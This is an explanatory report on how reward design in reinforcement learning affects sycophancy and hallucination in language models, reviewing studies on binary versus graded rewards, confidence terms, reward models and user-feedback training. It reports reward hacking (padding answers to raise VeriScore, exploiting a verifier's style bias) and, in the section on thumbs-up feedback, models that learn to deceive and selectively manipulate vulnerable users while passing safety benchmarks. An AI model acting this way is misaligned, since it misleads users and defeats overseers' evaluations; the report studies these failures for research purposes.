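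The probability shows how sure the judge is, as an average of repeated votes would, not how close the answer is to being right. If the judge samples its yes or no at random, using the probability instead only removes the sampling noise. The gain on the exam questions is therefore evidence that a less noisy reward helps, but not that partial credit for partly correct answers would help. The experiment also scaled rewards by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which avoids the noise that GRPO can magnify within a single group.

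The choice of grader mattered much more than the choice of resolution. In a further test with RLOO, the researchers used only binary rewards and increased the number of training questions from 20,000 to 100,000. Accuracy on the exam questions fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule that looked for the reference answer in the response, but rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the 7B judge. The two binary rewards ended 18 points apart, although the test may have slightly favoured the judge, since the model that marked the answers had also supplied the verdicts used to train the judge.

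### Factual errors in longer answers

The strongest result for a binary reward comes from work on hallucination, models' tendency to state falsehoods as facts. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on questions people had asked chatbots. For the binary reward, a larger model compared the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gave 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The continuous reward, VeriScore, split the answer into separate claims and gave the percentage that the pages supported.

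The table gives the percentage of false claims in long answers, the percentage of wrong short answers, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the general quality of answers.

| Model | Reward | Errors, long | Errors, short | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None (before training) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Continuous | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Binary | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |
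| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Continuous | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Binary | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

The binary reward reduced errors more than the continuous reward did, and it kept general quality about the same. It did so even though the continuous reward was more similar to the test for long answers, as both split each answer into claims and counted the false ones.

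VeriScore's weakness is that a model can raise its score without correcting its mistakes. An answer with ten claims, two of them false, scores 0.8. Adding ten obvious truths raises it to 0.9. The binary reward gives both versions 0. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore drifted towards vague, high-level statements, and they report that irrelevant but true facts could also raise the score.

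The binary reward instead encourages the model to say less. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 30 claims is free of errors 21% of the time and one with 14 claims 49% of the time, whereas the expected VeriScore is 0.95 for both. After binary training, the 8B model's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped incorrect claims. In a separate test with a weaker drift penalty, it wrote short, uninformative answers.

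On short questions, the binary reward taught the 8B model to decline to answer rather than guess. It declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, which cover people and things of varying fame, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers made it guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't lost knowledge.

But these two rewards also differ in what they measure. A claim that the web pages neither support nor contradict passes the binary check but lowers VeriScore. "I don't know" earns the full binary reward because it contains nothing to contradict, but VeriScore, as a percentage of supported claims, has no obvious value for an answer without claims. The researchers also stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps because other abilities were declining, while most other runs lasted about 2,000. The shorter training may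 explain part of the difference in errors, but not the drop in general quality.

Two further experiments come closer to separating the effect of what a reward measures from the effect of how finely it scores. In the first, Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a pass mark of 0.5. General quality still suffered, so making the score binary was not enough to prevent the problem. However, an answer could pass with half its claims unsupported, which is far more lenient than requiring no errors. A pass mark of 100% would have been more informative.

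In the second comparison, the verifier from the binary reward gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead. The model learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. This suggests that the finer scale did harm, since the verifier and the retrieved pages stayed the same. But the instructions defined the rating as the verifier's confidence that the answer contained no error, so it didn't measure how serious the errors were. An answer with a trivial mistake that the verifier was sure of should have scored lower than one with a serious mistake that it was unsure of.

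### Adding a reward for stated confidence

A continuous term can also reward something that the binary reward ignores. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give an answer along with its confidence, q, between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and one with 20% confidence scores −0.04. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns 0.36 on average by reporting 60% confidence and only 0.20 by reporting 100%. In general, a model that gives an answer with probability p of being right, and reports p as its confidence, earns p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

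This guarantee depends on the form of the continuous term. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier score, a model that gives an answer with a 10% chance of being right, and honestly reports 10% confidence, receives an average reward of about −0.23. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which receives a reward of 0.

Damani and colleagues compared this reward with one for correctness alone. On HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages, accuracy was about the same (62.1% with the confidence term and 63.0% without), but the term reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. In maths, accuracy was again level, and the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.40 before training. Training on HotpotQA for correctness alone widened it to 0.46,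 while training with the confidence term narrowed it to 0.21.

The model trained for correctness alone had never practised stating its confidence, so part of its disadvantage could come from unfamiliarity. Prompting it to reason about its uncertainty at test time reduced the HotpotQA gap only from 0.37 to 0.34, which suggests that the reward caused most of the difference. The improvement comes from rewarding honest confidence as well as correctness. The experiment did not test a finer scale for correctness.

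### How far this reaches sycophancy

These results apply best to sycophancy on questions with known correct answers, such as when a model abandons a right answer to a trivia question because the user objects. For these cases, the maths and exam results favour an accurate binary check, with the judge's probability as a reasonable substitute when matching answers is difficult. A confidence term might also help, since a model with well-calibrated confidence has a better basis for keeping or changing its answer. This is a guess, though, because none of these experiments measured whether a model changed its answer to please someone.

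The hallucination study seems close to the antibiotics example, but its reward would miss some of the failures that matter there. Its verifier's instructions include the line "Omitting information is not a factual error". A reply could therefore earn the full reward by explaining whether to take the leftover pills with food without mentioning that they won't help, or by asking how long the user has been ill. Training on this reward might stop a model from endorsing the pills without getting it to say that they won't help, which is an improvement but still leaves the user misinformed.

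VeriScore's dilution problem can also arise when grading sycophancy. If a grader scored the share of sentences free of flattery, a reply with one dangerous endorsement and nineteen sound sentences would score 0.95. The Meta study's seven-level scale avoids this problem because it classifies the reply as a whole. Its levels also describe what the reply does, so they come closer to measuring degrees of the trait than a judge's confidence does.

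Most of the tests above score answers or claims as right or wrong, so they would not show whether the remaining failures become milder, which is the main benefit expected of a graded sycophancy reward.

An experiment that isolated the effect of reward resolution would grade every reply on the same sycophancy scale and train several copies of one model for the same number of steps. One copy would receive the grade itself as its reward, and each of the others would receive a pass or fail based on a different threshold. A separate judge would then measure how often and how badly each copy failed, both when the user was wrong and when the user was right.

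## What training runs on sycophancy have shown

No published study appears to have changed only the number of levels in a sycophancy reward. The nearest studies train models on graded rewards or yes/no feedback, and they vary what the score measures. Each kind of reward reduced sycophancy in some runs and increased it in others.

### A reward in five parts

*Pressure, What Pressure?*, published in April 2026, uses the most elaborate graded reward. It separates two faults in a model, abandoning a sound answer because the user claims authority and ignoring the evidence in the prompt no matter who is asking. It argues that an ordinary reward model's single score mixes the two up.

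The training data has 800 sets, 200 each from mathematics, physics, opinion and political science. Each set contains one question and two passages of evidence that support opposite answers. In one set, the question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. One passage describes a Finnish trial in which recipients kept working and felt better, and the other cites estimates that such schemes reduce the supply of labour and would cost $3 trillion a year. The user always favours a basic income, but writes as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. Pairing each of the three users with each passage gives six prompts, and the evidence supports the user in three of them.

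Before training, a model answers the question once for each passage, with no user opinion in the prompt, and these two answers are the baselines. The reward compares each later reply with the baseline for the same passage, so the method doesn't need an answer key and can work on political questions.

A small neural network compares the baseline with the reply and gives three probabilities that add up to 1: the probability E that the baseline implies the reply, the probability C that it contradicts the reply, and the probability that it does neither.

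| Term | Formula | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − C | Every prompt |
| Following the evidence | E | Every prompt |
| Consistent position | E − C | Prompts where the evidence contradicts the user |
| Agreement penalty | H + probability that the user's opinion implies the reply | Every prompt |
| Factual correctness | E | Mathematics and physics |

H is 1 if a word-based detector finds hedging and 0 otherwise. The total reward is a weighted sum of the other terms minus the weighted agreement penalty. On opinion questions, the weight for factual correctness goes to pressure resistance instead. The researchers chose the weights by experiment, but the paper doesn't list them.

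The next table shows how the terms combine when a laureate praises basic income but the evidence is against it. The probabilities are invented and every weight is 1, so pressure resistance counts twice.

| Reply | Resistance | Evidence | Position | Agreement penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes basic income and cites the evidence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 3.43 |
| Finds merit on both sides | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
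| Agrees with the laureate | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.91 | 0.95 | −1.70 |

The evasive reply scores almost as well as the sound one on pressure resistance alone, because it contradicts nothing. The scores on the other terms are what distinguish the two replies.

The agreement penalty also applies when the evidence supports the user and a sound reply has to agree. With similar numbers, that reply would score 1.75 and a reply contradicting the user would score 0.14. This 1.6-point margin is smaller than the 5.1-point margin for sound disagreement. If the penalty's weight rose above about 2.7, the model would learn to contradict users who are right, an overcorrection that other training methods have produced.

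Most of this continuous reward, like the judge's probabilities, measures confidence rather than the degree of sycophancy. The network's confidence also seems to be high most of the time. Its average probability of a contradiction was 0.957 for the baseline pairs the researchers kept. In practice, the reward may therefore behave much like a weighted list of yes/no checks.

The researchers kept a question only if the network gave the question's two baselines a contradiction probability of at least 0.40. If a pair failed, they generated new answers up to five times and discarded the question if none passed. This removes questions where the evidence makes no difference to the answer. It helps GRPO only indirectly, because GRPO compared four replies to the same prompt, and those four can be equally good even when the two passages conflict strongly.

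### What the five-part reward achieved

The easiest result to interpret is stance consistency, the share of replies under pressure that don't clearly contradict the baseline. Across seven models, training raised its average from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. The models had little room to improve. Each wrote 714 replies in this test, so the factual gain is fewer than nine replies per model. The network that supplied the reward also judged consistency, so a model that had learned to exploit the network would score higher too.

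Two of the paper's other measures are hard to interpret because the paper defines each in two ways. In the main text, for example, a high "context faithfulness" score means that replies follow the evidence, but in an appendix that checks the measures on artificial replies, it means that replies ignore the evidence. The fully sycophantic replies score highest in that check.

SycophancyEval, an existing benchmark, provides a more independent test. It puts users' wrong suggestions into factual questions, a form of pressure that the training data didn't contain. Llama 3.1's rate of sycophantic answers fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, and four other models improved by about as much. All five still gave sycophantic answers more than half the time. Before training, the models rarely changed their answers when asked "Are you sure?", and training lowered that rate by at most four points. It also reduced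 their extra praise for work that users claimed as their own by two to seven points.

The figures for the other four models warrant some caution. According to the paper, this test has 200 questions, so every rate should be a multiple of half a percentage point, but only Llama 3.1's rates are. The improvements for all five models are also within one point of each other, a smaller spread than 200 questions would normally produce. Repeated runs might explain why the other rates aren't multiples of half a point, but they would less easily explain why the improvements are so similar.

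The gains were also limited in ways that match what the reward measured. The researchers wrote 200 prompts that hid the pressure in a story, such as a professor's opinion or a whole department's consensus. Llama 3.1 resisted both kinds of pressure better after training, but it didn't improve on opinion questions where the user had invested years in a position. On the ELEPHANT benchmark, scores for emotional validation and indirectness improved by 11 to 18 points, but the trained models were no better at questioning a user's framing or moral stance. Training had rewarded them for resisting authority, whereas those cases require a model to challenge the premise.

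The researchers removed the five terms one at a time to test whether all were necessary. Without the agreement penalty, a combined measure of hedging and agreement rose from 0 to 0.29, while the other measures barely changed. Without pressure resistance, the contradiction between replies to a mild and a forceful user rose from 0.03 to 0.15. These results support using several terms, since each seems to prevent a different fault. However, the terms for evidence and correctness share a formula, so on factual questions they act as one term with a larger weight.

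The researchers' results show that a detailed graded reward can reduce some kinds of sycophancy. They don't show whether the grading was responsible, because the researchers didn't also train a model on one overall sycophancy score or on a pass-or-fail reward.

### Five levels, different rubrics

In the Meta study of October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept the number of reward levels fixed and changed what the levels rewarded. They wanted to know whether a judge that rewards an admirable quality, such as empathy, would also reward sycophancy.

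The researchers started from a catalogue of 3,602 values that appear in real conversations with chatbots. A language model rated how likely each value was to encourage sycophancy. For the 200 strongest candidates, it predicted which reply a judge devoted to that value would prefer in 20 test cases. They chose 20 values, including supportiveness, courtesy and social harmony, for which the model predicted that the judge would prefer the sycophantic reply at least 85% of the time.

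Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The social harmony rubric, for example, favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a "suppressed" rubric that rewarded its opposite, such as a willingness to disagree with users and correct them.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each of the 40 rubrics, and once more with a neutral judge. Every run used the same settings, including groups of eight replies and a judge that gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5. They tested the models on SycoDrift using a separate grader, which recorded the yes/no flag for inappropriate agreement and the seven-level agreement score. The next table shows how much higher the models trained on emphasised rubrics scored than those trained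 on suppressed ones.

| Training step | Gap on the yes/no flag | Gap on the seven-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points | 0.02 levels |
| 250 | 1.07 points | 0.05 levels |
| 500 | 1.66 points | 0.09 levels |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points | 0.17 levels |

By step 250, the emphasised rubric had produced the more sycophantic model for all 20 values on both measures. At the end of training, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.88% with the emphasised rubric and 36.93% with the other, and the average agreement levels were 2.71 and 2.55. Supportiveness had the largest gap in the rate of inappropriate agreement, at 5.98 percentage points.

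The two gaps grew at about the same pace, so either measure would have alerted a developer to the problem, but they contain different information. If only the extra 2.95% of replies that failed the yes/no check had changed, each would have had to move almost six levels, nearly the whole scale, to shift the average by 0.17. A more typical failure might move a reply two levels, from neutral to implicit validation, which would account for about a third of the shift. Most of the rest probably came from replies that became more agreeable but kept the same yes/no verdict.

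This is evidence that rewards can change the degree of agreement in ways that a yes/no measure misses. Some of the additional change on the seven-level score may have been harmless, because that score also counts appropriate agreement.

The measures gave conflicting results for one run. The model trained on the suppressed empathy rubric was less agreeable on average than the neutral model, but it failed the yes/no check slightly more often. This could easily be noise. On the seven-level scale, 38 of the 40 runs had confidence intervals that overlapped the neutral run's. The comparison between paired rubrics is more convincing because all 20 pairs differed in the same direction.

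The neutral run had an inappropriate agreement rate of 37.89%, so the suppressed rubrics reduced it by only about one point on average, even though several of them explicitly rewarded corrections. The training prompts came from general conversation datasets, and the gap was still widening when training stopped. A longer run or more demanding prompts might have reduced the rate further, but a graded reward for candour doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

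The researchers had chosen the first 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, the results were mixed. Emphasising self-expression or awareness of context increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising clinical precision or realistic expectations reduced it. The rubric for data responsibility, which also reduced it, included a penalty for replies that confirm false information to please the user. All these runs used the same five levels, so the direction of the effect depended on what the rubric rewarded.

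### Reward models that prefer agreement

A reward model can favour sycophancy even without a rubric that rewards it. Shapira and colleagues (February 2026) measured how often this happens by adding a user's mistaken suggestion or objection to factual questions. They generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

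The researchers used best-of-N selection to test whether this preference predicts behaviour. In this method, a model writes N replies and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Larger values of N made the selected replies more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored endorsements higher, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. Best-of-N changes which replies the user sees but not the model. The researchers also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the trained version was more sycophantic.

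The theory predicts that weak training increases sycophancy when endorsements score higher on average than corrections. If training is strong, the average may be an unreliable guide because rare replies with extreme scores can matter more.

Suppose a model endorses a false belief in 30% of its replies and corrects it in the rest. Every correction scores 0. Nine in ten endorsements score −0.5, and the tenth scores 2 because it is unusually charming. Endorsements average −0.25, so the reward model appears to favour corrections. The next table applies the ideal filter described earlier, which multiplies by e^(r/β), at three strengths of the drift penalty β. It compares the raw score with a binary reward that passes any reply scoring 0 or more.

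| Drift penalty β | Endorsements after training on the raw score | Endorsements after training on the binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 26% |
| 1 | 36% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 9% |

With a strong drift penalty, both rewards reduce endorsements slightly. With a weak one, the continuous reward more than doubles them, because charming replies increase faster than all others. The binary reward prevents this by giving a charming endorsement no more reward than a correction. This advantage is unrelated to small scoring errors, the usual complaint against continuous rewards, but it depends on the bias being concentrated in a few replies. If the reward model scored most endorsements above most corrections, a binary reward could make the problem worse.

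Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that combines both kinds of score. It keeps the reward model's continuous score but subtracts a fixed amount λ whenever a reply endorses a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over endorsements, and m₀ its average over corrections. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

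In the example with β = 0.5, λ is about 0.88, and endorsements stay at 30% of replies. The researchers prove that this changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible while preventing an increase, but they didn't train a model with it.

A fixed penalty controls how often the model endorses false beliefs but not which endorsements it writes. In the example, charming endorsements would grow from 10% of all endorsements to 94%, because every endorsement loses the same amount and the charming ones keep their advantage. If charm makes bad advice more persuasive, the model could become more harmful even if it endorsed false beliefs no more often. A penalty that grew with the severity of the endorsement could prevent this if the grader could judge severity.

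### Penalties that read the model's internal state

The penalty requires a way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who used a linear probe, which measures a trait as a weighted sum of a neural network's internal activations. Subtracting the probe's measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

Selection is a fairly easy test because the model writing the replies never adapts to the penalty. During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to avoid the penalty without becoming less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make errors that training could exploit, particularly because users often imply their beliefs and neutrality is hard to tell from soft endorsement.

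A small student project at Stanford trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two-option questions in which the user always named the wrong answer. One run used a binary reward for the correct answer. Two others subtracted a graded penalty, based on a language model's rating from 0 to 100 of how far the reply deferred to the user.

On 200 new questions, the binary reward lowered the deference rating by 3.0 points and raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. The two runs with the graded penalty lowered the rating by 4.4 and 7.5 points and raised accuracy by 5 and 8 percentage points. This is the closest to a direct comparison of binary and graded rewards for sycophancy, and it slightly favours adding a graded term. But the penalty also added information about the reasoning in a reply, which the answer key ignores. The same language model provided the penalty and the final deference rating,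 which gave the penalised runs an advantage on that rating. The user was always wrong, so the test couldn't detect overcorrection.

The project also measured sycophancy from the model's activations. It compared the activations when the model was instructed to please users with those when it was instructed to be honest, and used the difference as a direction for sycophancy. In the binary run, the activations barely moved along this direction. In the runs with the graded penalty, they moved towards sycophancy by about a tenth of a standard deviation, even though the judge rated the replies less deferential. This shift came almost entirely from the wording of the replies, since the original model's activations shifted by the same amount when it read those replies.

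One run added the internal measure to the reward as another penalty. The measure fell by more than a standard deviation, but the judge's rating hardly changed. The different scales of the two penalties probably contributed. The judge's penalty could never exceed 1, while the internal penalty had no limit, and lowering the internal measure by one standard deviation earned as much reward as moving the judge's rating from 100 to 0. The experiment can't show which measure was more accurate, but it does show that a model can improve on one continuous sycophancy score without improving on another measure of the same trait. It also shows that a developer who combines continuous scores needs to check how much reward each one can contribute.

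### When users press thumbs up

Binary feedback has the same weakness if the people giving it like sycophancy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the kind of feedback that chatbot users give with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Language models played the users. Each round of training had three steps:

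1. The current model talks with many simulated users.
2. A program keeps the conversations with the best and worst feedback, and labels them good and bad.
3. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes the good responses likelier and the bad ones rarer.

KTO needs only a good or bad label for each response, whereas GRPO compares a group of replies to the same prompt. KTO therefore suits data from real users, who seldom rate several answers to one question. The labels were binary, although choosing the best and worst conversations presumably required a finer ranking first.

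The researchers tested four situations: users seeking emotional support, asking for help with a booking, wondering whether to do something harmful, and asking about politics. The models reliably learned harmful ways of pleasing these users. In one conversation, a chef who has given up heroin is nervous about a critic's visit and wonders about taking a small dose. The trained model calls this a great idea. In another, the booking system fails, but the model tells a couple that their anniversary table is reserved. The couple can't see the error, so they approve of the response in the short term.

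A finer scale wouldn't have solved this problem, because the chef might rate the advice to take heroin ten out of ten if he likes hearing it. Williams and colleagues also attribute the behaviour to flawed feedback rather than to the training algorithm, and they found similar results in early experiments with a different method.

Harmful behaviour appeared even when only 2% of users would reward it. The model learned to manipulate these vulnerable users, whom it could distinguish by small differences in what they wrote, and to behave properly with the rest. If it had treated everyone alike, disapproval from the other 98% would have outweighed the gain. An average approval rate or sycophancy score would hardly reveal this selective manipulation.

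On existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, many of the manipulative models scored no worse than before training, and some scored better. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations before training worked somewhat better, but in some cases the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

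These users were simulated, and the researchers designed the situations to tempt the model. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that feedback from real users may cause a related problem. In a May 2025 post, *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI explained what went wrong with the model's 25 April update. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic.

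OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o over sycophancy. Its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A simple example shows how an extra reward could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.1 above a flattering one, but the flattering reply gets a thumbs up 30 percentage points more often. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two signals, the flattering reply gets the higher total once the thumbs signal has more than a quarter of the weight. The thumbs signal can still be useful in most conversations, where a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

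OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before a launch, the company tries promising models on a small number of users and looks at measures that include the same ratings. This testing has a weakness, because a model that has learned to earn approval by flattering people would tend to do well in it.
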